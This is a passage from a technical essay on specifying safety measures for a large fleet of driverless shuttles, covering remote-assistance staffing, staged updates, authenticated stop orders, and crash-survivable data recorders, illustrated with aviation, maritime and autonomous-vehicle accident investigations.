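The most important defence is a shuttle that can finish or safely interrupt its trip using only what it has on board. Zhu said the Wuhan cars would ideally have pulled over to the roadside. According to the Phoenix article, the draft of a mandatory Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, requires a vehicle to rely on its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Chinese authorities have also proposed road safety legislation that sets out the responsibilities of autonomous vehicle manufacturers, as noted in the OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026).

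Shuttles must also be able to restart without remote staff. If the network fails for ten minutes, most of the shuttles will be waiting at stops when the connection returns. If staff must spend five minutes clearing each one to leave, ten people will need more than eight hours. Where a self-check alone is not enough, one compromise is to let a person release a whole group that stopped for the same confirmed reason, once each shuttle has passed its self-check. The operator should agree with the authority beforehand on whether that counts as human approval.

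Staged updates limit the damage from new software and maps. The operator could install a new version on ten shuttles, then on a hundred, and then on the rest, keeping the old version ready on every vehicle. Ten shuttles together run for about 110 hours a day. If nothing goes wrong in that time, the operator can claim with 95% confidence only that a serious fault occurs less than once in 37 hours. A week without faults on a hundred shuttles would raise that figure to about 2,600 hours. Staging would catch an update that regularly freezes shuttles, but not a rare fault, an expiry date that is the same in every version, or a server that fails only when the whole fleet uses it.

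Rate limits can apply to both operators' commands and shuttles' requests. Software at the operations centre could block commands to stop more than 20 shuttles a minute unless a second person approves. At that rate, stopping the whole fleet takes 50 minutes, which is too slow if the operator has discovered a fault in every shuttle's brakes, so the second person must be easy to reach. A shuttle that gets no answer to a request should wait longer before each new attempt, and the wait should vary slightly at random. Otherwise hundreds of shuttles will keep repeating their requests and may overload the server as it recovers.

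When these measures fail, the operator needs a plan for suspending service in part of the city. It could stop accepting passengers in a district when the average wait for remote help reaches two minutes, and send the shuttles there to their refuges when it reaches five minutes. Each shuttle should store the plan in case the order cannot reach it. It should also be able to play passengers recorded advice about whether to stay inside, because staff will not be able to speak to everyone.

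Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and large numbers of people who depend on the vehicles. They want local officials involved, since those officials know the streets but often have little power over the operator. For the shuttles, the city would have to agree in advance on where several hundred vehicles may park.

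### False stop orders

An attacker could also stop a fleet. On the night of 25 August 2023, someone stopped about 20 trains in north-western Poland by broadcasting false emergency signals. More false stops followed over the next few days. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested two men.

The signal belonged to an old analogue radio system that lets railway staff stop all the trains in an area. The signal carried no proof of who had sent it, so the equipment on a train could not distinguish a dispatcher from anyone else with a transmitter. Poland was already replacing the system with a digital one that authenticates its users.

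The same weakness would be worse in the shuttles, which, unlike trains, have no signals to protect them when they stop. An attacker who got into the operator's network could also reach all of them from anywhere, while the Polish signals worked only within radio range. Every remote order therefore needs a digital signature that the shuttle can check. Each order should name its intended shuttle and expire within seconds, so that a recorded copy is useless. No shuttle should contain a secret that a thief could extract and use to command the others.

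Authentication can't stop an attacker from jamming the radio, and a shuttle should respond to jamming as it would to any lost link. It also can't protect against an authorised employee who makes a mistake or acts maliciously, which is another reason to require a second person for large stops. An expired certificate could make the shuttles reject a genuine order, but they should still reject it, because accepting unsigned orders would leave the fleet open to a repeat of the Polish incident. The stop buttons on each shuttle must keep working without a radio link or authentication.

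### More staff or fewer requests

An operator worried about a surge in requests for help can hire more remote staff or build shuttles that need less help. Even 83 people on duty would be only about a twelfth as many as the 1,000 drivers that the shuttles replace, so cost is a weaker objection to hiring than it seems. Remote staff can also deal with events that no designer foresaw, and passengers trapped in a stopped vehicle want to speak to a person.

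About 75 of the 83 remote staff would have nothing to do on an ordinary day, and Bainbridge's work suggests that they would lose attention and skill. The fleet operator could give them other work and call on them when needed, but half the fleet may be standing still within five minutes, so they would have to be on site and keep their skills current. They can't help if the link to the fleet is down.

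Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. This is cheaper and works faster, but each confirmation check exists because someone thought the car might be wrong. At one request per shuttle per hour, the staff answer four million a year. Suppose they correct the shuttle's proposal once in 100,000 times, and one correction in 100 prevents a death. Removing the checks would lead to 0.4 deaths a year, which equals the EU's indicative limit for the whole fleet. A supplier therefore cannot dismiss the checks as a formality just because staff nearly always agree with the shuttle. But people who approve 99,999 proposals out of 100,000 may well approve the bad one too. The operator should measure how many errors the staff catch before relying on them.

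If remote staff prevent deaths, they are part of the safety system, and the safety evidence has to cover them. DGITM (2024), a French government paper on methods, proposes that the driving scenarios used to demonstrate safety account for the conditions of remote intervention. For the shuttles, those scenarios should include cases where staff answer late, answer wrongly or don't answer.

The case for vehicles that need no remote help is strongest for immediate safety, because a person may be too slow or out of reach. It is weaker for getting a stopped shuttle moving again, because an extra minute usually does little harm. The shuttle operator should staff for an ordinary busy hour and take shuttles off the road during a surge. Fourteen people can answer 1,680 requests an hour, enough for at most 168 shuttles if each makes ten requests. The shutdown plan must therefore include space for the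 other 832 shuttles in the fleet of 1,000.

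## Building a recorder that survives the accident

Baidu has not disclosed what stopped its cars in Wuhan, but most of them were undamaged, so its engineers presumably had the onboard logs. A crash or battery fire can destroy a log along with the vehicle. The shuttle's recorder therefore has to keep its memory intact through the accident and keep its power for as long as there is something to record. It also has to store enough hours of data to avoid overwriting what investigators need, and they have to be able to find the recorder.

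### What the memory has to withstand

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound, usually in the tail, which tends to hit last. The heavy protection covers only the memory, so the recording can survive even if the crash destroys the electronics around it. Regulators in many countries use the tests in ED-112A, a standard from the European aviation equipment body EUROCAE:

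| Test | Severity | Hazard it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | 3,400 times gravity (3,400 g) for 6.5 milliseconds | Hitting the ground or sea at speed |
| Piercing | A 227 kg weight with a 6 mm steel pin, dropped from 3 metres | Sharp wreckage |
| Crushing | 22 kilonewtons, the weight of about 2.3 tonnes, for 5 minutes | Wreckage lying on the recorder |
| Hot fire | 1,100 °C for an hour | Burning fuel |
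| Slow fire | 260 °C for 10 hours | Wreckage that smoulders after the flames die down |
| Water | The pressure 6,000 metres down, and 30 days in seawater | A crash into the ocean |

The shock figure is easier to judge as a change of speed. If the deceleration rises and falls as half a sine wave, the speed changes by 2/π times the peak deceleration times the duration. For the aircraft test, that gives 138 metres per second, or nearly 500 km/h.

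A steel or titanium shell lined with insulation protects the memory from fire, often with the help of a material that absorbs heat by melting or giving off water. If the insulation lets 50 watts through, an hour of fire delivers 180 kilojoules, which about 80 grams of water can absorb by boiling away. The chips stay near 100 °C until the water is gone.

Trains, ships and cars face different hazards, and their recorders have different protection:

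| Recorder | Speed change in the shock test | Hottest fire test | Water pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 138 m/s | 1,100 °C | 6,000 metres |
| US locomotive | 34 m/s | 750 or 1,000 °C | 15 metres |
| Ship, fixed capsule | 3.4 m/s | 1,100 °C | 6,000 metres |
| US car | About 16 m/s | None | None |

The American locomotive rule, 49 CFR 229.135, requires a crash-resistant memory in the leading locomotive of any train that runs faster than 30 miles per hour. The memory must survive a much milder shock than an aircraft recorder, 55 g for a tenth of a second, but five times the crushing force, because it may end up under a locomotive weighing more than 100 tonnes. For the hot fire test, the manufacturer can use either a 750 °C oven or a 1,000 °C open flame. Ships rarely stop suddenly, but they burn and sink, so their fixed recorder capsules must pass fire and depth tests as severe as those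 for aircraft recorders.

Cars have by far the weakest protection. Their event data recorder is usually part of the airbag computer, and US rules require only that its data survive the government's crash tests and remain readable ten days later. The rules do not require a fire test. In April 2021 a Tesla hit a tree near Houston and burned, killing two men. Police at first believed that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The fire destroyed the car's main data storage and damaged the airbag computer. A slightly hotter fire might have made that computer unreadable too, but the NTSB recovered its data with help from the computer's manufacturer. The data showed that someone had been in the driver's seat, wearing a seat belt and pressing the accelerator.

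The car standard is also too weak for the shuttle's collisions. Its test covers a shuttle that drives into a wall at 15 metres per second, but not one that meets a lorry ten times its weight head-on with both moving at that speed, which changes the shuttle's speed by about 27 metres per second. The locomotive test covers that collision, and its depth test would cover most harbours and rivers. Aviation recorders would be excessive. At roughly $25,000 each, they would cost the fleet $25 million, partly to protect against ocean depths no shuttle will reach. The locomotive standard, with the 1,000 °C flame rather than the oven, is a sensible starting point. But the shuttle's own battery may burn for longer than an hour or reignite the next day, so the supplier should also test the recorder in a real battery fire.

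Regulators have only begun to consider how recorder data could survive a fire after a crash. In November 2026 the Netherlands proposed terms of reference for a new UN working group on car event recorders, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The group, whose first meeting was scheduled for 30 November, would draft recorder requirements for automated vehicles and explore fire survival. The proposal does not commit anyone to a fire test, so a specifier who wants one has to put it in the contract.

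### Jeju Air flight 2216

Crash protection cannot preserve data on events that happen after the recorder stops. On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 abandoned its landing at Muan, South Korea, and struck birds. It then turned back, landed on its belly, overran the runway and hit an embankment. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died.

Both recorders stopped at 08:58:50, according to the Korean Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025). The aircraft was then flying at 498 feet and 161 knots (83 metres per second). The crew declared an emergency six seconds later, and the aircraft hit the embankment at 09:02:57. The recorders therefore missed the last four minutes and seven seconds, including the turn, the decision to land and the landing. The aircraft's position broadcasts stopped at the same time as the recorders, which AVweb's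 *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* treats as support for the theory that the aircraft had lost all electrical power.

Investigators prepared an update on the engines in July 2025 but withheld it after bereaved families objected. Reuters' *Jeju Air jet still had a working engine when it crashed* (2025), based on a copy of the update, reports that the left engine was less damaged than the right but was shut down 19 seconds after the bird strike. The right engine surged and gave off flames, yet was still "generating output sufficient for flight". *Did pilots shut down wrong engine before deadly Korean plane crash?*, by Yoon and Walker, adds that the recorders stopped five seconds after the shutdown, which probably cut the electrical power, according to a person familiar with the investigation. If both intervals are right, the recorders captured only about 24 seconds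 of the emergency.

The missing minutes leave room for conflicting accounts. American experts told Yoon and Walker that the right engine may have produced some thrust but not enough to keep the aircraft flying. The pilots' union disputes any suggestion that the left engine was healthy, since investigators found bird remains in both engines. Nobody has explained publicly why the crew shut the left engine down, whether their displays were working, or why they didn't lower the landing gear by hand. With four more minutes of data, investigators could probably have settled some of these questions within weeks.

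Instead, the investigation became a political dispute. The board published no progress report by the first anniversary because lawmakers were considering moving the board out of the transport ministry's control, according to Claims Journal's *A Year Later, Jeju Air Crash Report Delayed* (2025). South Korea's anti-corruption agency had found that the concrete embankment broke safety standards, which call for structures that give way on impact. Investigators had aimed to finish by June 2026, but 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026) reports that there was still no formal finding on the cause in late August.

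### Ten more minutes of power

A recorder independent power supply could have preserved the crew's voices. This small battery or bank of capacitors sits close to the voice recorder and charges while the aircraft has power. When that power fails, it automatically runs the recorder and the cockpit microphone for about ten minutes. It then shuts the recorder down so that silence doesn't overwrite the recording.

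The NTSB first recommended independent power for recorders in the late 1990s, according to Claims Journal. In 2002 a Garuda Indonesia 737 lost both engines in a storm over Java, and both its recorders failed. The US adopted a rule in 2008 that covered only new aircraft, with a deadline of April 2010. The FAA considered converting older ones too expensive, and the NTSB came to accept this. The Jeju aircraft left the factory in 2009, too early for the US rule. It also missed South Korea's own requirement, adopted in 2018, a year after the aircraft entered the country, according to The Korea Times' *Jeju Air crash investigation hits major snag*. After the crash, Korean officials said that more than half of the country's 101 aircraft of this model had no backup power supply.

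Ten minutes of backup power would have covered the four missing minutes of cockpit audio. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that investigators can also use recorded engine noise, warnings and the sound of the landing gear to work out engine speed and the timing of events. But the backup would not have saved the flight data, because the rules don't require backup power for the flight data recorder. According to the Korea Times, the usual reason is that an aircraft's systems stop sending signals once it loses power, so there is nothing left to record.

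That reasoning holds only if everything fails together, which didn't happen on the container ship Dali. The Dali left Baltimore on 26 March 2024, blacked out twice and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed and killed six road workers. NTSB's *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* attributes the power failures to a loose wire. Ships carry a voyage data recorder with a reserve battery, but the international standard requires that battery to power only the bridge microphones, for two hours. When the Dali lost power, its recorder continued to record bridge audio but stopped recording data from the ship's systems. According to the NTSB's first briefing, the gap in the data lasted about a minute and came some four minutes before the ship struck the bridge.

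The NTSB has since recommended that recorders keep taking the mandatory data from any system that still has power during a blackout. It also wants them to record conversations with the engine room, where the crew was trying to restore power. An investigator reconstructing a power failure needs to know which systems failed first and which came back, but the Dali's recorder stopped storing their data when the blackout began.

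The shuttle's specification should follow this recommendation. If one of its two power supplies fails, half the devices may keep working for minutes, and investigators will need their data to determine whether the shuttle handled the fault properly. The recorder should therefore draw power from either supply, isolated so that it can't pass a fault from one to the other, and have its own reserve power in case both fail. It also needs its own accelerometer, because the other devices will stop sending it data if both supplies fail.

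Ten minutes is a reasonable reserve for the shuttle too. It covers the 102 seconds needed to reach a refuge and much of what may follow, such as a fire starting or a second vehicle hitting the shuttle. A recorder that uses 10 watts needs 6,000 joules for ten minutes, about a tenth of what a phone battery holds. The supplier should test that reserve in an old shuttle when it is cold, because a failed battery that nobody has checked is a typical latent fault.

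### From two hours to twenty-five

Recorders also lose evidence when they keep running after an incident. A cockpit voice recorder stores sound in a loop, replacing the oldest recording with the newest. If a crash cuts the power, the recorder stops and keeps the last two hours. After a near miss, the aircraft keeps flying and the recorder erases the evidence unless someone switches it off in time.

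In July 2017 an Air Canada A320 cleared to land on a runway in San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead. It descended to 100 feet and passed over two waiting airliners before climbing away. By the time Air Canada's managers understood how serious the event was, the recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach. Investigators found several safety problems anyway but had no direct evidence of what the pilots had seen, said or decided.

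The NTSB responded in 2018 by recommending 25-hour recorders, and listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which it had lost recordings this way. By January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more. That month, an airliner lost a door-sized panel in flight over Oregon, and its voice recording was also overwritten. International standards already required 25-hour recorders on large commercial aircraft built from 2021.

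The FAA issued its rule on 2 February 2026. It applies only to new aircraft that already have to carry a voice recorder, but Congress had separately imposed a duty to refit much of the existing fleet. The dates in the table come from the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice to operators:

| Aircraft | When 25 hours becomes compulsory |
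|---|---|
| New airline aircraft, and other new transport aircraft with 30 or more seats | If built from 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with up to 29 seats | If built from 2 February 2027 |
| Other new aircraft under 27,000 kg | If built from 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airline aircraft, and other transport aircraft with 30 or more seats | By 16 May 2030 |

The objections on cost were mainly about refitting. For a new aircraft, a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and the FAA puts the total at $6.6 million a year. For an existing aircraft, the operator has to buy a whole new recorder for about $25,000. The FAA estimated that refitting 23,273 aircraft at that price would cost $582 million, and left refitting out of its rule. The NTSB counted only 13,500 such aircraft and L3Harris, which makes recorders, counted 8,243, which would lower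 the total to $338 million or $206 million. Airlines must refit whichever count is right, because Congress had already set the 2030 deadline. But specifying a long recording time is much cheaper before the vehicle is built.

Privacy was the harder objection. Pilots and their unions feared that employers would punish them for things they had said on earlier, unrelated flights, and that crews would talk less openly as a result. This matters because crews catch one another's mistakes by speaking up. The FAA answered that its rules bar it from using the recordings to fine pilots or take action against their licences, and that it had no reports of having misused one itself. But it has no control over what an airline does with a recording once the recorder is returned. The FAA told pilots to raise that with their employers, which leaves much of their concern unanswered.

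Two hours of recording would be even less adequate for the shuttle, which has no crew to notice an incident. If it brushes a cyclist who falls, rides home and complains three days later, the shuttle will have kept carrying passengers in the meantime. At eleven hours of service a day, even a 25-hour recording covers little more than two days, so the incident would already have been overwritten.

Ships offer a better model. Their fixed capsule keeps 48 hours of data, and a less protected unit keeps 30 days. The shuttle can do something similar because most of its important data takes up little space. Suppose it records 10 kilobytes a second of speeds, commands and faults, and its six cameras together produce 3.75 megabytes a second of compressed video. Thirty days of speeds, commands and faults would take about 26 gigabytes, and an hour of video would take 13.5. The protected module could therefore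 hold both in about 39 gigabytes, while an ordinary drive keeps older video for as long as space and privacy law allow. The privacy problem that recorders raise in aviation affects passengers here, which is a good reason to keep cabin sound for much less time than brake commands.

### A box, a float or a transmission

Aircraft recorders are bright orange, and each carries a beacon that emits a sound pulse about once a second when wet. Ships and search robots can detect it from a few kilometres away at best. When Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, its beacons were built to last 30 days, and search teams never detected them. They found the wreck almost two years later at a depth of about 3,900 metres. The memories of both recorders were still readable, so the crash protection had worked. Regulators later required beacons to last 90 days.

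Deployable recorders avoid the need for a deep-water search. When sensors detect an impact or water, springs or a small charge throw the recorder clear, and it floats and transmits its position. Some military aircraft and offshore helicopters carry them, and modern ships have a float-free capsule as well as a fixed one. However, a false signal can release the recorder over a town. A shuttle on a street gains nothing from ejecting its recorder, because the shuttle is easy to find, and the heavy metal box could hit a pedestrian or roll into a drain. The recorder is more likely to disappear afterwards, when a recovery firm tows the wreck to a yard and strips it, so the box needs a clear label and the operator needs to tell the police where it is.

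Investigators must also be able to read the recording. The Dali's recorder had to meet an international standard that requires the main unit to contain the software, instructions and special parts for replaying the data (NTSB, 2025). Yet in its final report on the accident, NTSB (2025) criticises the standards for manufacturers' playback software as inadequate. Proposed remedies include software that exports to open formats and bridge microphones on separate channels (gCaptain). A shuttle buyer can require an open format and ask someone outside the supplier to decode a sample recording before accepting the first vehicle.

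Live transmission sends the data to a server before the crash, so fire can't destroy it and nobody has to search for it. Air France 447 sent 24 automatic maintenance messages by satellite in its last minutes, and these pointed investigators towards the airspeed probes long before anyone found the recorders. Newly designed large airliners must now have an approved way to make their data available quickly after an accident, and designers can choose between a deployable recorder and transmission.

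The shuttles already have a mobile link. Sending 10 kilobytes a second from all 1,000 of them takes 80 megabits a second, which is little for a city's networks. Sending all their video would take 30 gigabits a second. The fleet could transmit its basic data continuously and send video only after an incident.

But transmission can't replace the protected box. A shuttle that sends its data once a second over a link with half a second's delay can lose the last second and a half before a crash that destroys its antenna. At full speed, it travels 22 metres in that time, which often includes the whole attempt to brake. It also loses the data from the impact and everything after it, and in the Cruise accident the worst part came after the first collision.

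The link may also fail for the same reason as the vehicle. Jeju Air's broadcasts and recorders stopped together, so a ground station that stored every broadcast would still have missed the last four minutes. A blackout like San Francisco's could also cut off the mobile network. If a broken link did stop the cars in Wuhan, a server would have received no data on what they did next. To learn how a vehicle responds to losing its network, investigators need a record that doesn't depend on the network.

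The shuttle should therefore keep its main record in a fixed, protected module and transmit a second copy. After a collision, the reserve battery can power the modem long enough to send the last minute of data, if the modem still works. The locomotive-grade module is too heavy for a small delivery drone and unnecessary for most warehouse robots, which move slowly and rarely burn. They can use ordinary memory with a small backup battery and copy the data to a server whenever they have a connection. A robot that works near large batteries or flammable goods is an exception, since a warehouse fire could destroy both the robot and a server in the same building.

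## Choosing the data to record and securing it for investigators

A memory that survives a fire is of little use if it holds only speeds and brake commands. Investigators could learn from it that the shuttle didn't brake for a cyclist, but not whether the cameras missed her or the software misjudged her path. The specifier should therefore start from the questions investigators will ask and derive the data from them:

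| Question | Data that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Who was in control? | The driving mode, each change of mode, stop requests and remote staff's inputs |
| What did the machine sense? | Camera images, laser and radar returns, and the state of each sensor |
| What did it conclude? | Each detected object's class, position and predicted path, and the shuttle's estimate of its own position |
| What did it command? | The planned path, the brake and steering commands, and any intervention by the runtime monitor |
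| What happened? | Measured speed, acceleration, steering angle and brake pressure, and signs of contact |

The recorder needs to log commands and measurements separately. If the computer commanded full braking and the brake pressure never rose, the fault lies in the brakes. If the computer never commanded braking, investigators have to look at the software and the sensors.

Each record must also identify the software, the map and the settings in use. During a staged update, two shuttles on the same street may run different versions, so an engineer who replays one shuttle's data on the other's software could get a different result.

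All the devices also need a common clock. If the camera's clock runs a tenth of a second behind the radar's, an object approaching at 15 metres per second appears in two places 1.5 metres apart. Standard network protocols can keep the clocks within a millisecond of each other, which reduces the gap to at most 15 millimetres. Setting the clocks to satellite time lets investigators match the record with outside sources, such as a traffic signal's log or a shop's security camera.

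### Reconstructing the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds largely from the car's own log. When the radar first detected her, the car was about 107 metres away and moving at 44 mph (20 metres per second). At 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking the software allowed, the car could have stopped in less than 30 metres. The log shows why it didn't:

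| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
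| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as stationary until it had tracked her for a little longer. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough, it treated her as travelling along the lane like other traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

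The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. The car was then about 22 metres from the pedestrian and needed 27 metres to stop at the software's braking limit, so it could not have stopped in time within that limit. But braking that hard immediately would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. Investigators can calculate this only if the log records both the time of detection and the car's speed.

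The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a recorder that stored only reported faults would have been empty, even though the design was at fault.

The data also contradicted the car's operator, who told investigators that she had been monitoring the tablet that displayed the automation's status. The tablet's log showed no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. A camera facing her showed that she looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and a video service's records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme.

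The Volvo's standard modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data, which helped NTSB verify the speeds in Uber's log but included none of the automated system's classifications of the pedestrian. The airbags did not deploy, and the airbag system was set to record a sudden deceleration only if the car lost 7 mph within a second. The car was still moving at 37 mph 0.7 seconds after hitting her. From the standard modules alone, investigators would have learned that the car held its speed, then slowed slightly and swerved at the last instant, as it might have with a distracted person driving.

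Uber's log was detailed, but a slight communication delay made it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. Whether the machine or the human acted first did not affect the conclusion in Tempe, but it could in a closer case.

### Crash recorders and automated-driving logs

The US rule on car event data recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, requires them to record speed, throttle and brake use before a crash, the change in speed during it, seat belt use and airbag timing. In December 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration extended the pre-crash period from 5 seconds at two samples a second to 20 seconds at ten. The new requirement would have covered the whole Tempe sequence in finer detail, but it does not include data on what the software detected.

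UN Regulation No. 160, in the text published by the European Union, defines an event as a crash or other physical occurrence that reaches a trigger threshold or sets off an airbag or similar restraint. The regulation excludes the date, the location and the vehicle's identity from the recorded data, which protects privacy but makes it harder to match a recording with an accident.

A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records what the automation did. The version in the lane-keeping rules, UN Regulation No. 157, is a list of occurrences. In the 2023 text from UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the regulation, it includes:

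- activation and deactivation of the system, and requests for the driver to take over
- suppression of a driver's input
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- detected collisions, severe failures and minimal risk manoeuvres

Each entry includes the date and time, a link to the software version, and a reason where one applies. The time may be wrong by up to a second either way. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring entries with the same timestamp to show their order, but the error still makes it hard to compare the log with another vehicle's.

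This log records who was driving but almost nothing about why the automation behaved as it did. In Tempe it would have shown that the automation was active until the operator intervened, but not the changing classifications.

UN Regulation No. 185, adopted by the UN forum in June 2026 but not yet in force, goes further. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of record: time-stamped events, such as leaving the operational design domain, and detailed data around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's movement and sensor information. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group agreed in April 2026 to make images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. That would have covered the woman's whole crossing in Tempe from the moment the car first detected her.

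According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, the group had also agreed definitions for detected objects in February. It put off deciding whether automated vehicles need a separate crash recorder, because the two recorders would overlap. One combined device would be cheaper for the shuttle, but it would have to store impact data at the much higher rate needed to analyse a crash.

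The 14-second period is too short for some accidents. A shuttle that loses a brake unit may take 102 seconds to reach a refuge, and a battery fire may start minutes after a collision. The shuttle should keep recording in detail until it has stopped and staff have released it.

### Choosing what to keep

Cameras and laser sensors on a driverless vehicle can together produce about a gigabyte of raw data a second. At that rate, recording a 14-second event takes 14 gigabytes, and recording 25 hours takes 90 terabytes. Keeping 25 hours from every shuttle in the fleet would take 90 petabytes.

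Flash memory also wears out as a device writes to it. A typical two-terabyte consumer drive can take about 1,200 terabytes of writing, or 333 hours at a gigabyte a second. The shuttle would wear out such a drive in a month. It can instead hold the last few seconds of data in working memory, which doesn't wear out in this way, and copy them to flash after a trigger. Working memory loses its contents without power, so the recorder's reserve battery has to last through the copying, which takes seven seconds for seven gigabytes at a gigabyte a second.

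The shuttle should keep the software's conclusions for much longer than its raw inputs. Suppose it tracks 100 objects, describes each in 100 bytes and updates the list ten times a second. Recording the list continuously takes 100 kilobytes a second, a ten-thousandth of the rate for the raw data, or 259 gigabytes over 30 days. From the list, investigators could see that the shuttle had detected a person and then lost track of her, but they would need the images to check whether the detection was right.

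The log of occurrences takes very little space, but it can still fill too quickly. The UNECE text notes that regulators were considering 2,500 timestamps as the equivalent of six months' use. A private car may need no more. But a shuttle that requests remote help once an hour, and logs both the request and the answer, will fill 2,500 entries in 1,250 hours, or less than four months. New entries will then replace the oldest ones. The specifier should therefore set a minimum period as well as a number of entries.

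### What triggers miss

A trigger based on a sudden change of speed works poorly for collisions with people, because a person weighs so little compared with a vehicle. If a three-tonne shuttle at 15 metres per second hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian and the two move on together, the shuttle slows by only

15 × 75 / 3,075 = 0.37 metres per second,

or 1.3 km/h. The usual American threshold is 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. To reach it, the shuttle would have to hit something weighing more than 500 kilograms, such as a horse. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of advice to the British government on DSSAD data, give collisions with pedestrians and cyclists as cases that a conventional recorder may miss.

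Contact sensors in the bumper would detect many of these collisions, but in some accidents nothing hits the bumper. A cyclist may swerve away from the shuttle and hit a kerb, or a standing passenger may fall when the shuttle brakes. A near miss causes no damage but may reveal the same defect as a fatal crash.

One remedy is to trigger recording based on time to collision, the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A shuttle 12 metres from a cyclist and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed such a trigger in November 2025, and industry groups submitted a position paper on the idea.

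The Commission later tested indicators of this kind on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, time to collision scored 0.832 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving and distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, an indicator that scores 0.832 ranks the crash as more dangerous about five times in six. That is useful for monitoring a fleet, but normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most recordings from such a trigger would probably be false alarms. If it fired once an hour, each shuttle would save 56 terabytes of raw data a year.

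Manufacturers reasonably object to triggers that fire too often. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), from the international associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, calls sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger for data that a vehicle must store for several months. It also calls the "last stop" trigger an unreliable sign of a crash. That trigger would be particularly poor for the fleet because a shuttle stops every few minutes. For cars, the same associations proposed adding triggers for vulnerable road users, rollovers and automatic emergency braking, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

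A specifier can reduce the burden of false alarms by saving less data after a weak trigger. The recorder might save only the object list and a few images when the time to collision is short, but it would save everything after contact, a monitor intervention or an emergency stop. Passengers and remote staff also need a way to mark an event, since a person may notice harm that no sensor measures. None of these triggers will cover every accident, so the shuttle should save its object list continuously.

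### A black box for robots

Robots that work among people have no equivalent of the car rules on recorders. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed a recorder that would continuously log a robot's sensor data and internal state. They call it "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to deploy a robot among people without one.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft open standard. One record identifies the robot and the person responsible for it, another describes the contents of the memory, and the rest hold operating data. The format has separate fields for each motor's demanded and actual positions, and it can store a code for each decision and the reason for it. Each record of operating data carries the robot's time and the recorder's, in case the two clocks differ.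 Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder should not disturb the robot.

The draft standard's main weakness is that nearly all the operating data are optional. A recorder could comply while storing little more than the time, with no sensor readings, commands or decisions. A buyer who cites the standard in a contract should list the data fields the recorder must store.

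The researchers began staging accidents to find out whether such data help investigators. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes plans for three accidents with real robots, involving assisted living, toys and autonomous vehicles. Volunteers would play the victims, witnesses and investigators.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, describe a later exercise with a powered suit that helps the wearer lift loads. In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, while wearing the suit, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul goes on working alone until the suit loses power as he lifts a box, which hits him in the face. The team briefed the volunteers only on their own roles, except for the one playing Paul, who also needed to know how the team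 would keep him safe. Two investigators arrived after the enactment, knowing only the type of robot. They inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then examined the log, which held 12 values for each second.

The investigators were highly confident that a power loss had caused the second accident, because every value in the log had dropped to zero at the time of the fall. They could not settle whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but a real and unplanned fault had kept the recorder from storing the muscle sensors' signals, so they had low confidence that Paul was telling the truth.

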